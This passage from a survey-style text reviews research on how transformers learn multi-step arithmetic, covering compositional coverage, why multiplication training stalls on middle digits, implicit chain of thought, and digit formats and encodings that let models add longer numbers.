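The model receives x₁, x₂, x₃ and the answer t, but never the intermediate value b. Both functions are random lookup tables, so the model cannot use regularities such as 3 + 8 = 8 + 3.

Suppose the pairs AB and CD both lead to the answer K when the third token is P, and both lead to M when it is Q. A learner can infer that the two pairs are interchangeable. If it has also seen that AB followed by R gives S, it can answer CD followed by R without having seen that input. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every shared context. AB and CD share two, P and Q. A training set's coverage is every input a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. A learner that relies only on such swaps should succeed inside coverage and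 do no better than chance outside it.

The team trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with 50 possible tokens. They tested the models on unseen inputs whose individual steps had all occurred in training. With 5,000 training examples, all of these inputs were covered at k = 1, which requires one shared context, but one was not enough in practice. In a run with 10,000 examples, accuracy was higher and improved sooner on inputs supported by more shared contexts. Accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted.

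In this experiment, unlike in the study of GPT-3, the researchers could examine the model's internal states. In one of the middle layers, the states for pairs that led to the same b clustered together, and the clusters were tighter where the training data contained more evidence. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, confirmed that the model used these clusters. These results link the training data to an internal mechanism, and that mechanism to success on particular inputs, at least for this artificial task.

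Chang and colleagues also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n possible tokens, the number of training examples required for all the unseen combinations grows roughly as

nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

In the experiments, the exponent c was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens would require about 4.8 times as many examples. GPT-2 models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters gave similar exponents, as did Mamba, a different kind of network. With three steps instead of two, the exponent was 2.58. It fell to 1.76 when the models learned to write out the intermediate values, because each step then became a separate, simpler prediction.

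### When an input matters twice

Unlike the two-step task, calculating 7 × 49 uses an input twice, with the 7 appearing in both 7 × 9 and 7 × 4. Calculating 9 × 47 also starts by producing 63, from 9 × 7, but swapping the 7 and 9 changes the answer from 343 to 423 because the first digit is used again in the next step. Grouping inputs by how they affect the answer therefore would not lead a learner to treat the two 63s as the same value.

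Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity. They tested it with a version of their task in which x₂ affects both steps. Even with 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations in the training data, GPT-2 did not reach full accuracy under the training schedule that had worked for the simpler task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 passes through the data, GPT-2 reached 96%, but it had formed a separate internal state for each combination of b and x₂ instead of one shared state for each value of the intermediate result b. Writing out b helped but did not fully solve the problem.

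High accuracy after such long training therefore does not prove that a model has learned a general procedure. GPT-3 may also have failed to grok because it was not trained for long enough. Its longest run made about 60 passes through 1.8 million problems, so it processed about 108 million examples, counting repeats. The small GPT-2 model needed about 1.8 billion on a much simpler task.

These experiments show what a model can do by pattern matching alone. Real arithmetic also allows the two other ways to generalize that Chang and colleagues name. A model can exploit a property of an operation, such as order not mattering in addition, or reuse one operation at several points in a calculation, as in column addition. Failure outside coverage is therefore not inevitable in arithmetic. Coverage also applies only to new inputs within a fixed task, and *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in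 Transformers* (2026) treats new combinations of whole tasks as a separate problem.

### Composition without a matching fragment

The small transformer that Exoo and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 generalized beyond the fragments in its training data. They withheld about 30% of all pairs of numbers, and the model still got 99.4% of the withheld additions right. If they withheld 1 + 3, the model never saw that sum, even with a variable in place of either number, so it had no fragment to recall for 1 + 3 = 4. The reversed sum 3 + 1 may have been in the training data, but if the team withheld the two orders independently, this would help with only about 70% of the withheld sums.

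In the model's circuit for problems such as b + 19 with b = 17, the first attention layer identifies the operands and links each assigned number to its variable. The second layer uses that link to fetch the 17. The MLP then adds 17 and 19 as it would plain numbers, using wave-like features that other models also use. When the researchers isolated this last part and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was correct 99.94% of the time. Fetching a value and adding it are separate operations here, and the model can combine them for numbers it has never seen together.

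The model also learned the two operations separately, first adding plain numbers and later fetching the values of variables. Until its attention to one variable improved, it failed on that variable in a position withheld from training. To generalize, the model needed a training set that included at least about a quarter of all number pairs, and about one problem with two variables for every five with none. Transformers can therefore learn to compose operations from examples alone, but this task has only two operations and never requires a carry.

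Pretrained language models seem to work through some calculations step by step and answer others directly. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step tasks, including adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. For 922, the intermediate value is 1,022 and the answer is 2,044. They used the logit lens, which translates internal states into tokens, to check whether the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 represented the intermediate value before the answer. They considered only cases in which the model could do each step separately.

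When the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the intermediate word appeared in almost every correct case, but the director's name almost never appeared when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. For adding 100 and doubling, the results varied from number to number. Across tasks, the presence of an intermediate value was only weakly correlated with accuracy (r² = 0.22). Whether a model answers correctly is therefore poor evidence of whether it carried out the steps.

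The missing intermediate values could in principle be an artefact of the method. Chang and colleagues found that the clusters in their models did not necessarily line up with the vocabulary, so the logit lens could miss them. An artefact is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Khandelwal and Pavlick obtained similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions. They did not test whether the cases that show an intermediate value also generalize better to new combinations.

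### Fragments and neurons

Subgraph matching resembles the heuristic ensembles that Nikankin and colleagues found in models doing short arithmetic problems, but a fragment ties exact inputs to exact results, as in 7 × 9 = 63, whereas a heuristic favours many results at once. If a model relied on fragments, its success on a problem should depend on whether the required fragments had occurred in training, while a model using a heuristic ensemble would not need them.

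The two accounts agree most closely on the digits that information gain predicts. Remainder heuristics are suited to finding the last digit of an answer, and range heuristics to estimating its size. Heuristic neurons may therefore have produced some of what Dziri and colleagues observed in the models' outputs, especially when GPT-3 and GPT-4 answered without written steps. Heuristics explain the recurring fragments less well, because those fragments contain specific intermediate values.

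A model could also use both, relying on a heuristic ensemble for a single step such as 28 + 6 and recalling from similar problems which step comes next. The clusters in the two-step task suggest another connection, since a neuron active for every pair leading to the same intermediate value would look like a heuristic on an activation map. Testing these possibilities would require an open model trained on written multiplications. Researchers could try to find and switch off the neurons that supply one fragment, such as the 34 in 7 × 49. If the model relies on subgraph matching, it should then also fail on 7 × 149 and 7 × 249, but still solve products that reach 34 from other digits.

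## Why training learns the easy digits and stalls on the rest

Trained models rely on heuristic ensembles and recalled fragments, even though long multiplication would fit the training problems better than any collection of partial rules. Part of the reason is that models are trained by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the prediction error, or loss, fastest. A rule that gets one digit right reduces the loss immediately, but one part of a longer calculation may not reduce it until the model has learned the other parts.

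### What each digit of a product depends on

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied products of two four-digit numbers. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Exact multiplication then works column by column:

sₖ = sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

Tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

dₖ = Tₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊Tₖ / 10⌋

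Here dₖ is the digit to write in column k, rₖ is the carry into the next column, and r₋₁ = 0. The running total Tₖ is enough to compute both dₖ and rₖ. The columns for 347 × 862 = 299,114 are as follows.

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 7 × 2 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 2, 7 × 6 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 2, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 | 86 | 5 | 91 | 1 |
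| Thousands | 3 × 6, 4 × 8 | 50 | 9 | 59 | 9 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 × 8 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| Hundred-thousands | None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When two three-digit numbers are multiplied, the hundreds digit depends on six of the nine digit products, three directly and three through the carry. The thousands digit depends on eight. Carries can also exceed 30 when the factors have four digits, whereas in the addition of two numbers they are only 0 or 1.

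Strictly, the leading digit of the product depends on all nine digit products. Changing 347 × 862 to 349 × 862, for example, changes the result from 299,114 to 300,838, and every digit is different. But Dziri and colleagues' figures for relative information gain suggest that a rough estimate from the leading digits of the factors is nearly enough to determine the leading digit. The middle digits can't be estimated this way.

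### Four digits that training never reaches

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication problems and their answers, written with the units digit first. On new problems, it got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full products. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 passes through the data and was the same after 60. A 12-layer model did no better.

The loss for the units, the tens and the leading digit fell to nearly zero almost at once, and the loss for the hundreds did so later. The loss for the four digits from the thousands to the millions never fell that far. Once the other digits were learned, these four supplied nearly all of the gradient, but following it no longer reduced the loss. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to its weights reduces the loss, although much better solutions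 exist.

The early success on the leading digit probably relies on the kind of estimate described above. During training, a model predicts each digit with the correct earlier digits in view. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, it already has the 1 in the millions place when it predicts the leading 4, which comes last. An estimate of about 40 million is then enough to identify the 4, because 31 and 51 million are too far away. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a rough size with an exact digit to add 36 and 59.

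The test problems were no longer than the training problems, so this was not a failure of length generalization. The model also got only about 1% of its training problems right, so it never reached the stage at which grokking can occur.

Training can still make progress while the loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often hold a partial solution during a plateau while their attention patterns slowly improve, and that the loss then drops suddenly. Longer training might therefore have helped Bai and colleagues' model, but *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports a six-layer model that trained on several times as many examples of the same task, about 25 million, and still never learned the middle digits.

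In the same paper, putting a space between neighbouring digits removed most of the stall. Accuracy on four-digit factors rose from 1% to 89% in the best of three runs, and to 78% and 80% in the others. The model again learned the outermost digits first and the two middle digits last, and its remaining errors were almost always off by one. The researchers suggest that the spaces help because, without them, each digit's position has to both represent that digit and predict the next one. They have not yet ruled out other explanations, such as the extra positions allowing more computation, and the 1% result without spaces comes from a single run.

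Other set-ups also exceed the 1% figure. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained the pretrained GPT-2 Small directly on 808,000 problems in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, and it got 29% of four-digit products right but only 1% of five-digit ones. They also cite MathGLM-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of shorter and longer problems, which scored 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit ones. Models trained directly on products therefore commonly stall, but how severely depends on the data, the format and the starting point.

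### Taking the written steps away

In ordinary chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Implicit chain of thought uses these steps only during training. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) first did this by training one model to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues replaced the imitation with a simpler method that gradually removes the steps.

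For 12 × 34, with all digits in reverse order, the model first learns to write "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by the answer "8 0 4", which together stand for 48 + 360 = 408. The next stage of training omits the first 8, the stage after that also omits the 4, and so on. After six such stages, the model has to write "8 0 4" immediately after the problem. Each stage adds only a little to the work the model has to do internally.

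With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 100% accuracy on four-digit factors and 99% on nine-digit factors, where the full written calculation takes 246 tokens. The training was delicate. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 made training fail, and removing steps from the end of the calculation instead of the beginning worked much worse. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

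Bai and colleagues used the same method on the two-layer design that had failed under standard training. With the same 80,800 problems, the model reached 100% accuracy. They could then compare the two models to look for what the failed one lacked.

The first experiment replaced single digits of the factors and measured how the logits of each answer digit changed. In the successful model, the logits of the middle digits changed when the digits they depend on were replaced, but in the standard model many of these dependencies were missing. A probe also recovered the running total Tₖ far more accurately from the successful model.

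Attention patterns suggest how the successful model gathers the products. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one pair of digits and stores the result at the current token position. In the second layer, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs they need. For example, the hundreds digit needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The model stores the first pair at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂, then retrieves all three when it outputs the digit. Bai and colleagues describe the whole pattern as a tree.

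The researchers acknowledge that this analysis is incomplete. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. This sum identifies the pair 7 and 8, but the model still has to turn it into their product, 56. The evidence for the tree also comes from attention patterns, rather than from removing a path and checking whether the model gets a particular digit wrong. The successful model does represent digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, as pretrained models do when adding numbers, while the standard model's hidden states show no obvious pattern.

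Bai and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by giving a two-layer model a hint about the running total. They attached a linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer and added its error to the training loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × average of (predicted Tₖ − Tₖ)²

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. With this term added, the model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the units, the tens and the leading digit first, as before, but then went on to learn the middle digits.

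Two layers are therefore enough to multiply four-digit numbers, and training can find suitable parameters if it has guidance about intermediate values. The 12-layer model had more than enough capacity, so its failure under standard training also suggests that the difficulty lies in training rather than model size. But the guidance is strong, since it supplies the exact running total for every column, which written steps would otherwise provide.

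These models succeeded at a fixed size, and none was tested on factors longer than those in training. Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit factors, and Deng and colleagues used only nine-digit factors in their nine-digit experiment. A tree that stores particular pairs at particular positions has no obvious place for the products of a fifth digit. By contrast, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2025) report in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* that their models multiply at about two to three times the trained length.

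### Clues that depend on other clues

Addition requires far less combining of digits, but models also learn it in an order that no school method uses. When Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add four numbers, the models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They kept to this order even when they wrote the units first, a format that suits carrying and that a later section discusses. Training took longer in that format. With two other position encodings, the models had still not learned the units digit after 2 million steps.

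When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, models learned the digits at both ends of the answer first, then those closer to the middle. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks similar problems into subtasks and finds that models learn the products of single digits before they learn to use carries.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order for addition with mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that relative information gain expresses as a share. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of one of the four numbers, and let e₀ to e₃ be the digits of the sum, starting with the thousands. For uniformly random numbers, they prove that

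I(a₁; e₀) > 0

I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0 for every j > 0

I(aᵢ; eᵢ | carry out of column i) > 0

A single input digit gives no information about a lower digit of the sum until the carry is known. If one digit in a column is 1 and the other is random, the last digit of their sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. But if the column produces a carry without receiving one, the other digit must be 9, and the sum must end in 0.

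On this account, the model first learns the thousands digit, the only one with a direct clue. In doing so, it learns to represent something about the carry from the hundreds column. This makes the clue to the hundreds digit usable, and the process continues to the lower digits. Zhao and colleagues measured the same quantities in the models' predictions during training, and each one rose to its value in the data at about the time the model learned the corresponding digit.

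The timing alone would be weak evidence, but the account also explains why randomizing the thousands digit kept the model from learning the lower digits. Further runs partly support the idea of a chain. With random hundreds digits and answers written in the usual order, the model learned the tens in about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000, and the units in about 200,000 instead of 40,000. With the units written first, it failed to learn the units.

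However, the model still learned the units digit when the tens digits were random, which should not have happened if every digit required the one above it. An internal estimate of the carry may matter more than a clean label for the digit above, and a model could obtain that estimate in another way.

Early in training, the models' answers scattered around the correct sum by several hundred, later by tens, and near the end by only a few units. The errors at each stage roughly followed a bell curve. The models behaved as if they were estimating the sum with growing precision, although they wrote it as separate digits. Range heuristics that narrow during training would produce this pattern, but nobody has examined these models' neurons to check.

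*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proposes a more general measure called "globality", the smallest number of input tokens that together carry usable information about the answer when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the input. The paper argues that transformers can learn a task efficiently only when its globality is small. A middle digit of a product seems hard by this measure, since a few input digits reveal little about it. But globality describes how difficulty grows with input length, so it cannot by itself predict whether training on four-digit factors will stall.

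### Partial skills that interfere

A model can learn the digits in an unusual order and still handle difficult carries. Zhao and colleagues took models that had reached at least 97% accuracy on random sums and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. Models that added two numbers scored 99.99%, and those that added four scored 95.2%. All the numbers had three digits, so the test did not measure generalization to longer numbers.

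Other tasks gave clearer evidence of harm. In one, models sorted four numbers with three or four digits each. The correct method is to compare lengths first, then order numbers of equal length by the first digit that differs. The models learned the lengths early and the digit comparisons mostly in parallel, so for a while they let a digit comparison decide the order when an earlier comparison should have settled it. Given 2774, 524, 996 and 875, a model at step 150 often began its answer with 2, as if 2774 were the smallest. This type of error reached 78% and then fell as training continued.

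A subtler problem remained at the end. The models sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the input but combined the digits of two that were. To test whether conflicting cues cause this, Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of list:

- In 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999, the second digits put 6589 before 6682, but the last digits suggest the opposite order.
- In 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999, the second and last digits suggest the same order.

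The models mixed up digits in 6.63% of the conflicting lists and 3.61% of the agreeing ones. A left-to-right comparison of the numbers would end at the second digit, so the last digits should make no difference.

A follow-up test complicates this explanation. When the team changed 6682 to 6672, so that the two middle numbers no longer shared the digit 8 in third place, the mixing errors disappeared, although the last digits still conflicted. After writing the shared 8, the model may continue with the last digit of the other number, and the conflicting cue would make this error more likely. The sorting errors would then reflect a copying fault as well as competition between comparisons.

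### Larger models and longer word problems

Zhao and colleagues found that models with about 10, 20 and 100 million parameters all learned the digits in addition in the same order, from the thousands to the units. The larger models needed more steps to learn the task. They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text, which got none of these sums right beforehand. It also learned the highest digits first, but it had not reached full accuracy when training ended after 200,000 steps.

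These results show that neither a modest increase in size nor exposure to text leads a model to learn addition from the units digit upwards. They are weaker evidence on whether larger models end up with a general procedure, because the tests tracked the order of learning, and different orders could lead to the same procedure.

To look for similar weaknesses in complete language models, the team added one to six clauses to each of 50 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. One clause, added to a question about boxes of crayons, adds four boxes with six green crayons each. The team tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, three of them specialized for mathematics. All ten became less accurate as the number of clauses grew.

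In some wrong answers, a model left out one term of the final sum or counted it twice, which Zhao and colleagues compare to the mixing errors in sorting. In others, it added incorrectly, as in 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 32, where the correct sum is 28. They say the decline does not prove that these models use the same mechanisms as their small transformers.

Accuracy on the word problems falls with length, but the evidence that learning order explains the drop still comes from the small models, because small error rates compound in longer problems whatever method a model uses. Some of the added clauses also depend on earlier ones ("Riley has 10 fewer stuffed animals than Tenly"), so the longer versions can require deeper chains of reasoning as well as longer sums.

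### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that these dependencies come from how the problem is laid out and processed, and that multiplication itself does not require them. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

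To show this, Wei writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its two digits. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, this gives nine products, each 0 or 1. At every step, the values move one cell diagonally towards a column at the edge, where those with the same place value add up. If a cell in that column totals 2 or more, it keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes a carry to the next cell. After six steps, the column contains 100011, which is 35. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

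Wei trained a 321-parameter neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, to carry out these steps. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied every sampled pair correctly at all tested lengths up to 4,096 bits, although the tests above 16 bits used only 50 pairs per length. This is strong evidence of a general procedure by the definition used here, and the number of steps grew with input length.

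The result supports Wei's claim about multiplication, with a qualification about what "dependency" means. The leading digit of 347 × 862 may depend on the 7 in 347 in any layout, but the grid lets that information travel in many short steps instead of one long jump. A standard transformer that writes an answer directly computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take thousands of such steps before writing a digit.

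The grid also provides much of what the stalled transformers had to learn, since it contains every digit product from the start, arranged by place value. Wei trained the automaton on random intermediate grids, with the correct next grid as the target. This is more detailed guidance than the running totals that enabled Bai and colleagues' model to succeed. The numbers were also binary, so the automaton never had to learn a multiplication table. Wei acknowledges that decimal carries would need a more elaborate encoding, but expects the steps to stay local.

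Wei also gave the same grids and single-step training to small transformers with 6,625 parameters. They predicted individual steps perfectly during training, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to apply the step repeatedly to larger grids. Wei attributes this to attention weights that change with the size of the grid, a version of the dilution problem in long sums. A local layout is therefore not enough for these transformers, so the result does not contradict Bai and colleagues' diagnosis of the models they studied. Wei's experiments do not address whether the automaton would learn its rule from problems and final products alone, as the stalled transformers had to.

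## Formats and architectures that extend to longer inputs

Like Wei's automaton, transformers can handle inputs far longer than those they were trained on when researchers give them enough help. For addition, researchers have changed the order of the digits, labeled digits that belong together, or lengthened the sums step by step during training.

The sum 653 + 49 = 702 is hard for a model that writes from left to right. The tens digits add up to 9, so the leading 7 depends on a carry from the units, which the lookahead rule ignores.

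### Writing the units first

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues reversed the answer, so that the model writes 702 as 207. The model first adds 3 + 9 = 12 and writes 2. The next digit depends on 5, 4 and the incoming carry, which the model can recover from the previous column because 3 and 9 give a 2 only by making 12. It writes 0, recovers the next carry in the same way, and writes 7. The model needs only the previous column to find each carry, however long the numbers are.

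Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) report in *Position Coupling* that this format improved accuracy and let models learn from fewer examples, but that the models typically still added only numbers up to the trained length. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the remaining difficulty to finding the right digits. Adding two digits and a carry involves a small, fixed set of cases, but in longer numbers the model must match digits at unfamiliar distances. In their tests, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and tested on 11 often added the digits next to the correct ones instead.

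### Giving matching digits the same label

One remedy is to write labels into the text. With these index hints, the example becomes

a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2

To write the digit after the label "c", the model finds the digits after "c" in both numbers. The labels double the length of the text, and the model has to write them as well as the digits.

Position coupling puts the same information into the position encoding. Cho and colleagues pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer, which gives 653 + 049 = 2070. Digits with the same place value then share a position number:

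| Place | First number | Second number | Answer | Shared position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 3 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Tens | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Thousands | | | 0 | 5 |

The equals sign has position 9, so at every step the model finds the digits for its next column one position below the token it has just read, however long the numbers are. In training, the numbering starts at a random point, so training on short sums covers all the positions that longer sums need.

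Cho and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers and counted a length as solved if median accuracy over eight runs exceeded 95%. Models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest sums their encoding allowed. The team kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums from each run, so those sums influenced model selection, although no model trained on them.

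A control experiment separates the effect of alignment from that of exposure to later positions. The researchers gave every token its own position and started the numbering at a random value, so training also covered the later positions, but the models still extended poorly. Shintani's tiny models failed partly because longer inputs used untrained positions, but training those positions is evidently not enough when the model still has to work out which digits match. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a similar result for other tasks, where randomly shifting the positions in training improved performance on longer inputs but did not make it perfect.

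*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a closely related method, Abacus embeddings. This method reverses all three numbers, so the example becomes 356 + 94 = 207, and numbers the digits within each one. The 3, 9 and 2 have position 1, and the 5, 4 and 0 have position 2. No padding is necessary. During training, the count starts anywhere from 1 to 100.

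After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard transformers with these embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Combining the embeddings with repeated layers and a fresh copy of the input at each layer raised this to 99.1%. The models could handle about 120 digits, which matches the range of positions used in training, since a 20-digit number whose count starts at 100 ends at position 119.

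Abacus embeddings line up digits by place value, which helps with longer numbers but not with longer lists of numbers. McLeish and colleagues also trained transformers to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. When tested on numbers of up to 30 digits, models with Abacus embeddings scored 69%, compared with 55% for FIRE, a general-purpose encoding that learns how strongly attention should depend on distance. On lists of up to 30 numbers, models with Abacus embeddings scored 10%, compared with 21% for FIRE.

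### Adding one digit per round

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, kept the architecture unchanged and changed the training schedule. A model that has learned sums of up to a certain length can often solve sums one digit longer. The researchers had the model answer these longer sums, added its answers to the training data, trained it further and repeated the process. For instance, a model that can add 653 and 49 would next answer four-digit sums like 2,653 + 1,049, and training on those answers would prepare it for five-digit sums.

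The team began with 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the digits of every number reversed. Each round added 50,000 sums of the next length, labelled with the model's own answers. The model reached 100 digits with nearly perfect accuracy after 84 rounds and about 4.2 million self-labelled sums, so it had trained on sums of nearly every length on which it succeeded. This shows that correct answers at one length can help a model learn the next, which is a weaker result than extending from 16 to 100 digits in one jump.

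Reversed addition worked without any check on the answers. On harder tasks, such as multiplication with written steps, wrong answers entered the training data and caused more errors in later rounds. Lee and colleagues controlled this by using length or a majority vote to discard suspect answers.

| Method | Training sums | Longest sums | Accuracy on longer sums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index hints with FIRE | Up to 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% in the best of 10 runs |
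| Position coupling | Up to 30 digits | 200 digits | Median over 95% |
| Abacus embeddings | Up to 20 digits | 100 digits | Average of 92.9% |
| Abacus with repeated layers and input | Up to 20 digits | 100 digits | Average of 99.1% |
| Self-improvement | Up to 16 digits, then self-labelled | 100 digits | Nearly perfect |

### The same recipe with different seeds

The first row of the table comes from Zhou, Alon and colleagues, whose best model added numbers up to 2.5 times as long as those it was trained on. Their recipe combines reversed numbers, index hints, FIRE and randomly spaced positions. In ten runs that differed only in the random starting weights, every model had almost no training error and added numbers within the trained range perfectly. Their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. In McLeish and colleagues' summary, some models were nearly perfect at 100 digits and others scored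 zero at 90.

The order of the training examples also mattered. Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, and accuracy varied considerably even between runs with the same starting weights. Using a model with about ten times as many parameters did not clearly reduce this variation. How far models generalized also depended heavily on the training length. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer inputs, while those trained on up to 20 digits generalized to 25 and those trained on up to 30 generalized to 45.

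The successful models appear to add column by column, with occasional mistakes. Apart from two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit. Errors were about as common with carries as without, and they occurred throughout the number, whereas a heuristic ensemble should fail mainly on the leading digits. At 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, the models would make about one mistake in 5,000 digits.

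### What the designer supplies

In each of these remedies, the designer builds part of the column addition procedure into the task. Reversal supplies the order in which to process the columns, and index hints, position coupling and Abacus embeddings indicate which digits belong in the same column. In self-improvement, the designer decides when the sums get longer and by how much. The networks still have to learn to add single digits, carry, and repeat the same step for each column. Their success shows that gradient descent can find a procedure that works on inputs much longer than those in training.

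Ordinary pretraining rarely includes these task-specific changes. Numbers in text usually appear with the most significant digit first, and standard positional encodings number tokens by their order in the text. Lee and colleagues consider it unclear how far such changes would transfer to general-purpose models. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus embeddings work alongside standard positional encodings, but they did not test their models on natural language.

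With position coupling, six-layer models did slightly worse on long sums than models with one to five layers, and Cho and colleagues suspect that deeper models find shortcuts that work only for the lengths seen in training. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. The attention patterns in their trained models closely resembled those in the proof. This resemblance is better evidence of a general procedure than accuracy alone, but it does not establish that the trained models add numbers the same way as the transformer in the proof.

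Wei builds even more structure into another automaton, this one for addition. It snaps its internal values back to discrete states so that small errors cannot build up. Wei reports 100% accuracy at a million digits after training on 16 digits. Because the design ensures that the same rule applies everywhere, the result is little evidence of whether a transformer would discover such a rule.

### Tasks with short programs

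Transformers extend to longer inputs on some tasks without special encodings. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained them to count from one number to another, so that given "2 5" they would write "2 3 4 5". After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, a model counted sequences of 100 almost perfectly. A simple rule works at any length: read the last number written, stop if it equals the endpoint, and otherwise write the next number.

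To predict which tasks behave like this, the team used RASP, a small programming language that mimics a transformer. A program can change each token separately, combine two sequences position by position, or gather information from earlier tokens that pass some comparison, as attention does. It cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The team's restricted version is RASP-L, and their conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

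- One transformer, with fixed parameters, can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can describe how it does so.
- The training data rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Shintani's two-digit sums violate the last condition, because the carry-flag rule fits them all and is simpler than adding the hundreds digits.

The conjecture predicts that models will extend poorly to longer inputs on ordinary addition, because nobody knows a suitable RASP-L program for it. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) classifies parity the same way. The parity task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and the obvious method updates a running answer at every symbol. The conjecture applies to a task in a particular format, because changing the format can make a short program possible. Zhou, Bradley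 and colleagues, who proposed the conjecture, obtained strong extension on both tasks by adding index hints or written intermediate steps.

Multiplication should be even harder by the same reasoning, because the number of digit products in a column grows with the length of the factors, and a program without loops has to combine them all before it can write that column's digit. This is an inference from the conjecture, and it could be wrong if a short program for multiplication exists.

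Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use the conjecture to predict behaviour and do not claim that trained networks contain the programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a reason to doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn, which is that a large, randomly initialized transformer would mix many computations together before it could single out a useful one. The variation between seeds supports this caution, since all ten models with index hints trained on the same task in the same format, but only some extended well to longer inputs.

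In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop a mathematical theory of an idealized learner that prefers simple transformers. They ask whether, as its training examples get longer, the learner eventually settles on a transformer that is correct at every length. Such a guarantee does not establish how long the examples must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues for quantitative guarantees, and notes that the scaling laws that predict a model's loss fail to predict its performance on longer inputs.

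Other results show limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, however it is trained. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove that one attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions, as in finding a person's grandparent, once the functions cover enough cases. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues point out that a transformer takes at most about n² operations to produce a token from n tokens, so no transformer can solve tasks that need n³ operations. These limits cannot explain failures on long sums, because a single layer can add very long numbers if the digits are aligned, as Cho and colleagues prove.

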